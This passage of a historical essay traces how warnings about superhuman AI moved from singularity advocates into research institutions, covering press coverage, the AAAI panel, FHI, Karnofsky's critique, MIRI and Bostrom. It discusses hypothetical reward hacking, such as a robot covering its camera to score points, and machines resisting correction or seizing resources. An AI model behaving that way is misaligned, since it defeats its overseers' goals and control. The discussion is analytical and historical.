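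Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, written for the business readers of *Forbes*, called the speakers "tech soothsayers" and described the "cargo-cult enthusiasm" around the singularity. But she also met two hedge-fund managers who had flown in from London because they thought the subject vital to long-term investing. She went for a sceptical view to Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had not attended. He told her that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity: "We don't think about it." Rabkin is only one student, but his remark may be the most useful sentence in the article, because most coverage left readers to guess whether computer scientists agreed with the speakers or had never considered the matter.

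Reporters described the same conference differently. Myers heard "wild applause" for Kurzweil in New York. A sceptical live-blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), a conservative journal, also heard great applause, but saw a few people try and fail to start a standing ovation. Carl Zimmer, describing Chalmers's talk in Scientific American, assured readers that Chalmers was not insane. Zimmer was a speaker himself by 2012.

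Shermer (2012, *In the Year 9595*) made fun of the previous year's Summit, where a wireless fault had stopped a demonstration of small robots. He predicted that the singularity was ten years away "and always will be". The joke suits the record of AI forecasts up to then, but the wireless fault is not evidence about AI progress over the next ten years.

### The engineers' magazine and the newsweeklies

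Zorpette's special issue came out in June 2008 in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large professional society for engineers. He wrote its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, out of exasperation with what he saw as credulous science reporting, and he told readers that the emperor had no clothes. He thought people would eventually build a conscious machine, but much later than Kurzweil predicted. He also found it suspicious that the predicted breakthroughs always came soon enough to save the people predicting them.

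The articles expressed more mixed views than the introduction. Hanson described an economy transformed by intelligent machines. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi expected machine consciousness but doubted that anyone then alive would upload their mind. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) called the whole story "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". Vinge wrote the final article.

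Two people who read that issue in the same month summarised it in opposite ways. The first thought many of the contributors were sceptical and wrote, in *IEEE Spectrum issue on the Singularity* (2008), that immortality, uploading and runaway AI were emotional distractions from the real issues. The second, jbcarr83, wrote on Slashdot in *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity* (2008) that most of the articles supported the view that the singularity would happen. An editor's mocking introduction shows how he framed the subject, but it isn't evidence of what his readers came to believe.

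The same caution applies to *Time*, whose February 2011 cover on the singularity read "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* noted that the line ran on every edition worldwide. The closest earlier example was *GQ*'s December 2009 cover line that things were about to get really freaky, printed beneath a photograph of the singer Rihanna.

Grossman told a mass audience that the singularity was "a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth", but also described the 2010 Summit as "a curious blend of Davos and UFO convention". He used "Singularitarian" in its older sense, for anyone who took the idea seriously, activist or not. He discussed the danger briefly near the end, writing that bringing a superior life-form into your own biosphere was "a basic Darwinian error". Most of the rest was about Kurzweil, faster computers and ageing.

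Advocates were pleased with Time's cover story on the Singularity. The Foresight Institute's *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil, AI and nanotechnology* called the coverage "generally favorable", and Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* called it "pretty respectful". But these were people who already followed the subject, and they were judging how well the magazine had treated them. Nobody seems to have surveyed opinion before and after the cover to see whether it changed anyone's mind.

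In December 2011 *Businessweek* published "Guardians of the Apocalypse", about groups trying to prevent human extinction, including the Lifeboat Foundation and the Singularity Institute. The article described the singularity as "a sort of nerd rapture" and compared the worst case to the fears of the Unabomber.

On LessWrong some readers were furious. One thought the description went beyond exaggeration into deception. Another pointed out that the Unabomber comparison was roughly accurate, since his manifesto did consider machines enslaving humanity, and someone replied that an accurate comparison can still prejudice readers. Another reader expected an attack after the opening and was surprised by how respectfully the second half treated the Institute. He took this as a sign that the Institute was becoming known as a saner alternative to Kurzweil. One article is weak evidence for that, but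 his comment suggests that by 2011 some of the Institute's sympathisers thought its association with Kurzweil was hurting its credibility.

### The AI profession's answer

AI researchers mostly ignored all this until Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, decided someone should respond. In 2008 he commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. The panel had 25 members, including the chairs, according to AAAI. They were leading researchers such as Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Margaret Boden and Sebastian Thrun, who had spoken at the first Summit. None of the members came from the Singularity Institute.

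The AI researchers split into three groups, on loss of control, disruptive advances in the nearer term, and ethics and law. After months of email and telephone calls, 19 of them met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Asilomar was famous for a 1975 meeting where biologists had agreed on rules for altering genes. The biologists had halted some experiments before that meeting, but the AI researchers felt no such urgency and openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

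The press covered the panel before its report was published. In July, six of the panellists gave an hour's briefing at a conference in Pasadena, listed in the programme as IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Ten days later, The New York Times published *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). The article opened with researchers who were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating limits on research. It mentioned only further down that they had generally discounted centralised superintelligence and worried more about criminals using AI, robots that could kill on their own and the loss of jobs. Mitchell said the meeting had made him want to speak out about the collection of personal data.

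The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who knew several of the panellists, thought the article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". He wrote in *The Singularity* (2009) that he did not expect a singularity because human thought went beyond anything a computer could do. But David McAllester, who had chaired the panel's group on control, told him that it would definitely happen eventually and could happen within a couple of decades. McAllester expected computers to become easy to talk to first, and later expected one to improve itself repeatedly, which he called the "AI Chain Reaction".

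The panel was not unanimous, though its August report could suggest that it was. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. They reported a shared view that researchers should find better ways to understand and verify what complex systems will do. Some panellists also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could establish how likely the different kinds were.

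The group on control also suggested telling the public that these "radical outcomes" were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But if the field still needed to define an intelligence explosion before it could judge the likelihood, it was too early to announce that the likelihood was low. Horvitz and Selman gave no probability and no argument to support this reassurance. The judgement of 25 leading researchers still deserved more weight than a conference audience's enthusiasm, but outsiders had no way to check it.

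They also seem to have been responding to someone other than the Institute. Horvitz and Selman traced the utopian view to Kurzweil and the catastrophic one to popular novels and films. AAAI's terms of reference had mentioned Good and Vinge, but the interim report did not name either of them, or Yudkowsky, or Bostrom, who had been writing about the danger for years. Kurzweil's fame had evidently made it easy to overlook people who took the same possibility seriously but thought it would probably end badly.

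Horvitz and Selman (2012) republished their findings in a scholarly collection as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*. An accompanying comment argued that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, since more and more people would get involved, "mostly for happy reasons".

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that warnings had come from outside AI and had felt "too alarmist". Five years after the panel, he wrote, a good fraction of researchers felt differently. His main reason was that machines had begun to see and hear, thanks to far more computing power, much more data and neural networks, which many researchers had given up on. He did not credit the advocates with persuading anyone. If he was right, progress in the laboratory changed the profession's mind, though a calmer tone in 2009 might have won the Institute a more polite hearing.

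### Was it a religion?

One of Horvitz's remarks to the *Times* spread further than his findings. He told the paper that "technologists are replacing religion" and that their ideas resonated with the Rapture, the moment when some Christians expect God to lift believers up to heaven. A reader called Strudelkugel picked this out as the story's "money quote" in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* on Slashdot.

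The novelist Ken MacLeod had already made the comparison in 1998, when he called the singularity "the Rapture for nerds" in *The Cassini Division*. The joke describes one kind of believer well, who expects to leave a failing body behind while everyone else misses out.

In his article for Zorpette's issue, Horgan turned the joke into an accusation, calling the singularity a religious rather than a scientific vision, born of an understandable longing to escape death. He also argued that confident dates for it are pseudoscience because neuroscientists know so little about how the brain produces a mind, and that engineers who indulge the fantasy are neglecting war, poverty and climate change.

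Horgan had offered a diagnosis, but the religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci offered a historical explanation in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*. He had compared writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which people who feel trapped in a corrupt world look forward to a new one and to purified bodies to enjoy it in. In his view, Western expectations of transcendent computers and uploaded minds result from this inheritance. He noted that different attitudes to intelligent machines are common in Japan, as one would expect if culture shapes the hope. But this difference is better evidence about why Americans found uploading attractive than about where the whole idea came from, since Good's 1965 argument did not include the prospect of a new body.

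Hughes knew the movement from inside and drew finer distinctions. In *Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008), he compared its factions with religious movements that expect a sudden transformation of the world. Some such movements trust that everything will turn out well, some despair, and some believe that a chosen few must save everyone. He put the Singularity Institute in the last group because it hoped that a small team would write the one program that protected humanity. Yudkowsky's talk of saving the world fits this description well. Hughes criticised how people responded to the forecast but accepted the forecast itself, telling the 2007 Summit that machine minds greater than human ones were very likely within fifty years.

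Yudkowsky had anticipated the charge. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, he made it a rule that the singularity had to be a natural event. This rebuts the claim that Singularitarians believed in the supernatural, but Horgan had not claimed that. A person can believe in a natural event for religious reasons, and Yudkowsky's commandments and talk of holiness made the suspicion reasonable.

Other details fit the charge less well. Believers in a prophecy are usually sure how it ends, but Yudkowsky had put humanity's chances at 30% or less and later publicly renounced his original plan. Kurzweil joked about it by including in his book a photograph of himself dressed as a street-corner prophet. In Discover's *Singularity Summit 2012*, the writer felt ridiculous having to explain that the regulars did not regard Kurzweil as a god and routinely disagreed with one another.

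Kurzweil's serious answer was that he had followed the data. He told Grossman that people naturally think in straight lines, as when they judge where an animal will be in twenty seconds, and so underestimate anything that keeps doubling. That is a fair reply to the charge of "pseudoscience" when it comes to the price of computing, which anyone can check. But no graph shows how close programmers are to writing a mind, or that the result will be pleasant. Yudkowsky told Horgan that AI was "a software problem" and that nobody could use such curves to predict when it would be solved.

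When Horgan put the charge to him directly, Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalysing people, and that "this never works". He asked Horgan to imagine an AI that makes an improvement to itself of size d. The improvement makes it clever enough to find another of size k × d, then another of k² × d, and so on. Everything depends on k:

- If k is 0.5, the improvements add up to at most 2d and the process fizzles out.
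- If k is 0.9, they add up to at most 10d.
- If k is 1.1 and stays there, fifty rounds add up to more than 1,100d, and the total keeps growing.

The value of k depends on how hard it is to improve an AI, not on whether Singularitarians fear death. Yudkowsky did not prove that k is above 1, but he pointed to indirect evidence, for instance that chess programs had not run into diminishing returns when they passed the best human players, and that human brains are not vastly larger than those of chimpanzees. A critic could dispute what either comparison shows about AI.

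Motives still matter in one way, because most people can't assess k and have to rely on what apparently well-informed people tell them. Suppose someone gives a singularity a 10% chance, then hears a clever engineer predict one. If engineers are three times as likely to make that prediction when it is true as when it is false, the chance rises to 25%. If the engineer would have predicted it anyway because he is afraid of dying, his prediction is not evidence either way, and the chance goes back to 10%, not to zero.

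Zorpette's complaint about convenient dates is the best version of the religion charge because it helps readers identify engineers who would have made the same prediction regardless of the evidence. It counts against Kurzweil, who needed his own life-extension programme to work if he was to see 2045, but much less against someone who expects the machine to kill him.

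## How did research institutions change the case for AI risk?

In 2001 the people warning about superhuman machines mostly belonged to mailing lists or to a nonprofit with one full-time employee. By 2016 researchers at Google and Oxford were publishing on the same danger, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, was warning his colleagues about it. Many of these researchers were new to the subject, but others, including Bostrom, had been on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s.

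### AI on a list of dangers

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, put superhuman AI on a list with asteroids, nuclear war and disease. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal. He divided existential disasters into four kinds:

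- A "bang" is sudden extinction.
- In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into posthumans.
- In a "shriek", posthumans arrive, but the world they live in is a narrow and undesirable one, for instance because one uploaded person controls it.
- In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses whatever made it valuable.

Bostrom ranked the "bangs", his term for sudden extinction disasters, roughly by how likely he thought they were. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, as it would have on the mailing lists. Nuclear war was second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in was third, and badly programmed superintelligence was fourth. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%, but he called this a subjective opinion and gave no calculation.

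Readers could now worry about AI without accepting anything about a singularity, because AI was one entry in a catalogue of risks that also included comets. But a reader who found the simulation entry ridiculous might stop before reaching AI, the fourth item. Bostrom also warned against "good-story bias". People see many films in which heroes defeat robots and almost none in which humanity suddenly dies out, so they probably overestimate how plausible the first is and underestimate the second. Yudkowsky had told writers to stress the quest, which is the sort of story Bostrom thought misled people.

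The paper was academic in form, but it came from the same circle. According to the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, it grew out of a talk Bostrom gave at one of the institute's gatherings. He was at Yale when he published it. The peer-reviewed journal it appeared in had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, so his reviewers probably shared many of his assumptions. The idea took another decade to reach *Global Policy*, a journal for people who study government. There, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argued that on many theories of value, even a small reduction in existential risk is worth an enormous amount.

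### An institute at Oxford

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, reports that this part was enough to fund a few people for three years. One of Bostrom's first hires was Sandberg, another Extropian, and Drexler joined later.

FHI's early work was mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, and it turned to AI in the early 2010s, when machine learning was advancing again. Before then, it had already helped Yudkowsky publish in academic books. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited for Oxford University Press, included a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI. Bostrom also wrote a chapter with him for a Cambridge handbook. Yudkowsky had no degree and had been making his case online for years. Now editors and professors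 who would never have read SL4 could find his argument in a library.

FHI also trained people. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time there and later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. The developers of the major language models all came to rely on it.

The quality of FHI's work is harder to judge. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, told Ough that much of it was poor and perhaps even harmful. She thinks that studying AI, disease and climate change as separate risks hides the institutions that produce several of them at once. FHI usually answered that a small group can't expect quick results from trying to reform those institutions.

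The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of Oxford University, which also gave the university the power to close it. The philosophy faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, said that his colleagues valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". After the donor and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. Oxford froze FHI's hiring in late 2020 and closed the institute in April 2024, telling Bostrom that the university lacked the capacity to manage it.

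### Karnofsky's objections

The Singularity Institute had no university to answer to, but it did have a persistent critic. Writing for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky regretted that many people laughed off the risks of AI, yet he did not think the Institute was a good place to give money. In May 2012, Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, gave three main reasons:

1. Suppose the Institute designed a Friendly AI and 100 of the world's most capable people checked the argument that it was safe. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. There could be a mistake in the proof, in the definition of safety or in the machine's picture of the world, and nobody would have run an experiment first.
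2. The Institute ignored the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the user the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought programmers could build very powerful AI the same way, so that it worked out the best action and reported it instead of carrying it out.
3. The Institute's scenario required many things to be true at once. He thought there was a better than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly AI would turn out to be meaningless or irrelevant.

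If the first and third objections are right, there is less than a 10% chance that a finished theory would matter and less than a 10% chance that it would then work, or under 1% overall. The chance is lower still because the Institute would first have had to finish the theory. Even so, half a million dollars a year would be cheap for a 0.5% chance of saving humanity. Karnofsky's case against donating therefore depends heavily on the second objection, that the Institute's work might make things worse if it was steering programmers towards agents.

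He also doubted the organisation. It published little, and it claimed unusual insight into rational thinking without the achievements he would expect from such insight. Thiel and Kurzweil supported it, but he had found no statement from either agreeing with its specific views. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from it, about 22% of that year's budget.

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director, read a draft and said the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but not yet clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky had offered to read up to 50,000 words of official replies, and the Institute sent him 13,940. In the discussion of his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser said he was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit the accounts. The board had chosen to report the theft even though it expected to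 lose donations. Some sceptics were unmoved, and one summed up the reply as "yes we are bad but we will improve".

Yudkowsky replied to the point about tools by arguing that anyone can check a route on a map, but people may be unable to check a superintelligence's plan and would have to trust the program that chose it. Other readers doubted that the Institute could stop anyone else from building an agent. Karnofsky had already argued that a programmer reckless enough to release an agent for the sake of power would not use the Institute's theory either. Companies later turned chatbots that answered questions into agents that carried out tasks. This counts against Karnofsky's expectation that tools would be the normal form of AI, but not against his claim that they are safer.

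The third objection was about timing as much as probability. When Karnofsky and Tallinn talked in 2011, Tallinn wanted someone to develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. But he admitted that nobody knew when anyone would need them. Karnofsky compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

Karnofsky's critique mattered partly because he didn't mock the Institute. He treated it as a charity that ought to publish its arguments, win over informed outsiders and set goals it could fail to meet. He later took AI risk much more seriously. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for some time he had thought his main disagreement with the Institute's supporters was about how to treat tiny chances of huge benefits. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell under his leadership, had given the Institute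 more than $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That is about 27 times the Institute's 2009 budget.

### Dropping the word "singularity"

Seven months after the critique, the Singularity Institute sold its best-known event, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a California organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded to teach people about new technologies. Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase on 6 December. The Institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. It told supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team".

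The new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was deliberately dull. Researchers consulted about possible names had said they might feel awkward working somewhere that sounded narrow or "partisan" (MIRI, 2013). MIRI also pointed to university laboratories with equally general names. In the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one reader approved of the change, saying "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

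The work changed too. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, most of its effort from 2006 until early 2013 had gone into outreach, including the Summits. Now it wanted to do mathematics. In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) explained that researchers could state some problems about Friendly AI precisely enough to work on them as mathematics, and hoped to turn the philosophical ones into mathematics as well. Its example was the "Löbian obstacle", which arises when an AI tries to trust a better version of itself:

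1. Suppose an AI acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe.
2. It designs a cleverer successor that will follow the same rule.
3. It can't foresee each thing the successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever T proves safe really is safe.
4. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a consistent system of this kind can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The AI therefore can't get its general guarantee.
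5. It could give the successor a weaker system that T is able to vouch for, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

Mathematicians could engage with this without holding any view about the end of the world. Muehlhauser, in *Greetings from The Executive Director*, was thrilled that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft of MIRI's first mathematical result within hours. He noticed that mathematics won academic attention much faster than philosophy or forecasting did. The mathematics mainly showed that MIRI could do research that outsiders could check. A theorem about self-trust is not evidence that anyone will build a dangerous AI, and the neural networks that were already overtaking other methods in 2013 did not choose their actions by proving theorems.

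MIRI also began to publish more like an academic department. For 2013, MIRI (2014) listed four papers aimed at journals, one of them by Muehlhauser and Bostrom, and four chapters in a peer-reviewed book. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) left most public outreach to FHI, newer institutes at Cambridge and MIT, and Stuart Russell, the textbook author at Berkeley. MIRI did not make public campaigning a priority again until 2023.

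### A bestseller and a letter

The most effective outreach of 2014 was Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press. It grew out of the AI chapter of a book he had been writing about catastrophic risks in general. Bostrom made the familiar case that a machine could have almost any goal, that nearly any goal would lead it to protect itself and gather resources, and that good behaviour while it was weak would prove little.

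Yudkowsky and others had been making much of the case for AI risk online for years. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom set it out at length, along with the objections, and warned in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong. His message was hardly milder than theirs, and he ended by comparing humanity to small children playing with a bomb. The book sold very well, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. In October 2015, Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

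Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up investment firm, called Bostrom's book "the best thing I've seen" on the subject and went on to lead OpenAI. Ough suggests that executives like Altman might have been less alert to the power of superhuman AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly, since warning about a powerful technology also promotes it. Bostrom told Ough that it was too early to say whether FHI had done good or harm.

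The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 by Tallinn, Tegmark and three others, gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and circulated an open letter. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction or the singularity. It cited Horvitz and Selman's 2009 panel as a forerunner, and both men signed it, along with many leading researchers.

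Someone who thought the talk of extinction was absurd could sign this letter in good conscience. That helps explain why so many people signed, but it also makes the signatures poor evidence that the profession now believed Bostrom. The letter was a call for researchers to do more research, whereas Yudkowsky had asked people to join a crusade and Joy had asked them to give up their work.

Musk also gave $10 million for research on AI risk. In the first round, the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, an average of roughly $190,000 each, which was more than enough for a professor to pay a student to work on the subject. MIRI had been working on it for longer than almost any other applicant, but its main grant was $250,000, under 4% of the total.

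### From the solar system to a vase

Researchers kept the central claim but illustrated it with a different example. In 2001, the year Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, Bostrom circulated the first version of his paper on existential risk. He imagined a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

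In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their main example was a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase if it was told to move a box across a room but not that the vase mattered. If its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess, it might shut off its vision instead of cleaning.

The arithmetic is the same in both cases. Suppose the robot earns a point for every minute in which its camera sees no mess. If tidying the office takes 20 minutes, a robot that tidies earns 40 points in its first hour, while one that covers its camera earns 60. A program that picks the highest score will cover the camera, without any malice. Bostrom's machine likewise gets closer to its answer by using more matter, and its calculation assigns no value to the life of the person who asked.

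In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei, Olah and their colleagues described five problems: harmful side effects, cheating on the reward, supervising a machine when people can check only some of its work, exploring without doing damage, and coping with conditions unlike those in training. For each they suggested experiments on existing systems. To keep a robot from breaking a vase, for example, designers might penalise it for every change it makes to the room. They noted that a badly designed penalty could lead the robot to stop people from changing things too.

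"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out superintelligence on the grounds that extreme scenarios were unnecessary and made the discussion too speculative. This made the paper easier to accept, but it also proves less. Bostrom's conclusion requires a machine with the wrong goal and enough power that nobody can correct it. The paper's example of a cleaning robot that breaks a vase illustrates only the wrong goal, because the owner can switch the robot off and try again.

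Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, described AI safety as a young academic field with regular workshops at the big AI conferences but no conference of its own. One of its main ideas was to have a machine infer what people want by watching them, rather than rely on programmers to specify the goal correctly. Andrus and colleagues still traced the field partly to worries about a singularity.

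| | Early advocacy, about 1999 to 2006 | Research-led approach, about 2013 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Programmers, futurists and possible donors | AI researchers, academics, foundations and officials |
| Kind of evidence | Analogies, thought experiments and projected dates | Theorems, academic papers and proposed experiments, with many of the old thought experiments |
| Vocabulary | Singularity, Powers, Friendly AI | Existential risk, superintelligence, alignment, accidents |
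| Requested action | Help to write a seed AI, or pay for it | Do research on stated problems, or pay for it |
| Funding | A few small donors and one or two rich ones | Universities, foundations and technology billionaires |
| Gatekeepers | List moderators and the Institute's founders | Journal referees, university departments and grant panels |

### Why did researchers start listening?

Bostrom's position at Oxford can't be the main reason. He had been running FHI for about four years when Horvitz and Selman reported in 2009, and they didn't mention him. The post probably helped him find a publisher and get a hearing at the United Nations, but it had not made AI researchers read him.

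Better arguments account for more of the change, if "better" means more useful to researchers. The claim that a machine might pursue the wrong goal was in print by 2001, and *Concrete Problems*, by Amodei, Olah and others, did not make it more frightening. But the paper gave researchers who agreed with it problems they could start programming on, when those who agreed with Bostrom in 2002 had found little they could do.

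Famous supporters probably had more influence on the public than on the profession. Musk, Gates and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who also signed the letter, were not AI researchers. Many of the people Russell needed to convince, by contrast, had learned the subject from his book. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the Institute lacked impressive endorsements, and Russell's support was the kind he had asked for.

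Donors funded work on AI risk for years before AI researchers took much interest in it. Without Thiel, Tallinn and Martin, MIRI and FHI might not have existed in 2014. Musk's $10 million came after *Superintelligence* and the conference, so it can't have caused either, but it gave researchers a practical reason to work on safety whether or not the book had persuaded them.

Progress in AI is the explanation that best fits the dates. In 2009 AI researchers called their field's results disappointing, and they had little reason to worry about succeeding too well. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals at recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin, and in 2016 a DeepMind program defeated one of the world's best Go players. Selman himself gave progress as the main reason his colleagues changed their minds.

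Faster progress made researchers willing to listen to warnings about AI. They took up the problem of AI systems with the wrong goals, in terms that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their colleagues had spent more than a decade working out. Without that work, they might have worried only about jobs, privacy and weapons, as most of the 2009 panel had. Ough thinks that without FHI the world would still have started governing AI, but later and with fewer people trained to do it. Nobody can test that, but it seems about right.

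### Old ideas in new institutions

In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) noticed that writers in the new field were still following Yudkowsky's 2001 framework, in which the first superintelligence is either friendly or hostile and a hostile one usually results from a technical mistake. Pueyo, an ecologist, thought this left out politics. He imagined machines that serve their companies perfectly in an economy with few rules. The companies that pay out least in wages and dividends would keep more of their earnings and outgrow the rest, until people had little income and no influence. Better alignment between a machine and its owner would not solve this problem, which is similar to one Hibbard had raised in 2003.

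Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, described people in AI safety as an "epistemic community". According to Silva and Oduro's summary of the idea in *Whose Safety* (2026), its members share a concern with catastrophe, methods and overlapping sources of money, and they built much of their community outside universities. If ten researchers learned the subject on the same forum and have grants from the same donor, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of ten people who reached the same view separately. This is true to some extent of any small new field, so it doesn't show that the researchers are wrong.

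The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). Their acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe, effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and time, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements continue the eugenics of the early twentieth century, which ranked people by intelligence, and that they promise utopia while threatening apocalypse.

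There is evidence for part of the alleged link to eugenics, beyond the Extropian past that Bostrom, Sandberg, Drexler and Yudkowsky shared. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed "dysgenic pressures", meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, among the ways humanity could fail. However, he thought the process was too slow to matter and noted that IQ scores had been rising. In a 1996 email to the Extropians' list, he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He published the email in January 2023, when he learned that Torres had found it, and called it disgusting. Oxford investigated and told him that it did not consider him a racist. The link to eugenics is weaker for people who came to the field later through machine learning. Transhumanists also generally wanted individuals to choose their own enhancements, whereas the old eugenicists had used state power.

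The usual reply to Gebru and Torres is that an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical concept of correlation, which scientists of every political opinion now use. Likewise, the robot that covers its camera earns 60 points no matter who thought of the example, so a critic who wants to refute the argument about wrong goals has to find a false premise in it.

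That reply works less well for questions about priorities. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers rose from about 35 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to nearly 1,300 (6.4%) in 2025. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers from the whole period mentioned race, and none focused on it. This is partly because Silva and Oduro put each paper in a single category and defined research on discrimination as ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias could hardly count as safety. Still, conferences have limited space and donors have limited money, and the people who decide what "safety" covers also influence which harms researchers study.

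The argument's origins matter most where it depends on what people should want. Bostrom classed humanity surviving but never becoming posthuman as a "crunch", a type of existential disaster. A transhumanist might readily accept this, but someone content for people to stay roughly as they are could agree with everything he wrote about badly programmed machines and still not see that outcome as a disaster.

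## Does the language of survival help or harm public understanding of AI risk?

Many leading AI researchers signed the 2015 open letter, which did not mention extinction. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that focused on it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had cut the text to one sentence, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war.

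The statement revived an old argument about tone. Some people who worry about AI think the early advocates' apocalyptic talk discredited the subject and led respectable scientists to avoid it for years. Others think the mistake was to speak softly, and that the public took notice only when well-known people said plainly that AI might kill everyone. Both claims are hard to test because AI was changing the whole time.

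### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured how the *New York Times* had covered AI since 1986. Horvitz had chaired the 2009 panel. He and Fast collected every article the paper published from 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million, and kept the roughly 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and marked which hopes and fears it expressed from a list that included a good singularity, a bad singularity and losing control of AI.

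The newspaper published far more about AI from late 2009 onwards. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned the fear of losing control also grew, to more than three times its 1980s level.

This weakens the simplest version of the first claim. The fear was already rare in the newspaper before the Extropians had a mailing list, so it had little respectability for the advocates to destroy. They may still have delayed the later rise in coverage, and counting articles can't rule that out. Fast and Horvitz did not know what had caused the rise, but they noted that it followed advances in neural networks and the newspaper's front-page story about Horvitz's panel.

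Fast and Horvitz also found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. A mention is not necessarily a warning, since one of their examples of the growing fear is that same 2009 story, in which most of the scientists had discounted a takeover by superintelligence.

Newspaper articles are only a rough guide to what readers believed. Opinion polls about AI were still recent in 2016, and pollsters had not repeated them over time, according to Fast and Horvitz. Without repeated polls from the 2000s, nobody can measure how SL4, the Summits or "3 Laws Unsafe" affected public opinion.

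### From the extinction statement to the Hinton Lectures

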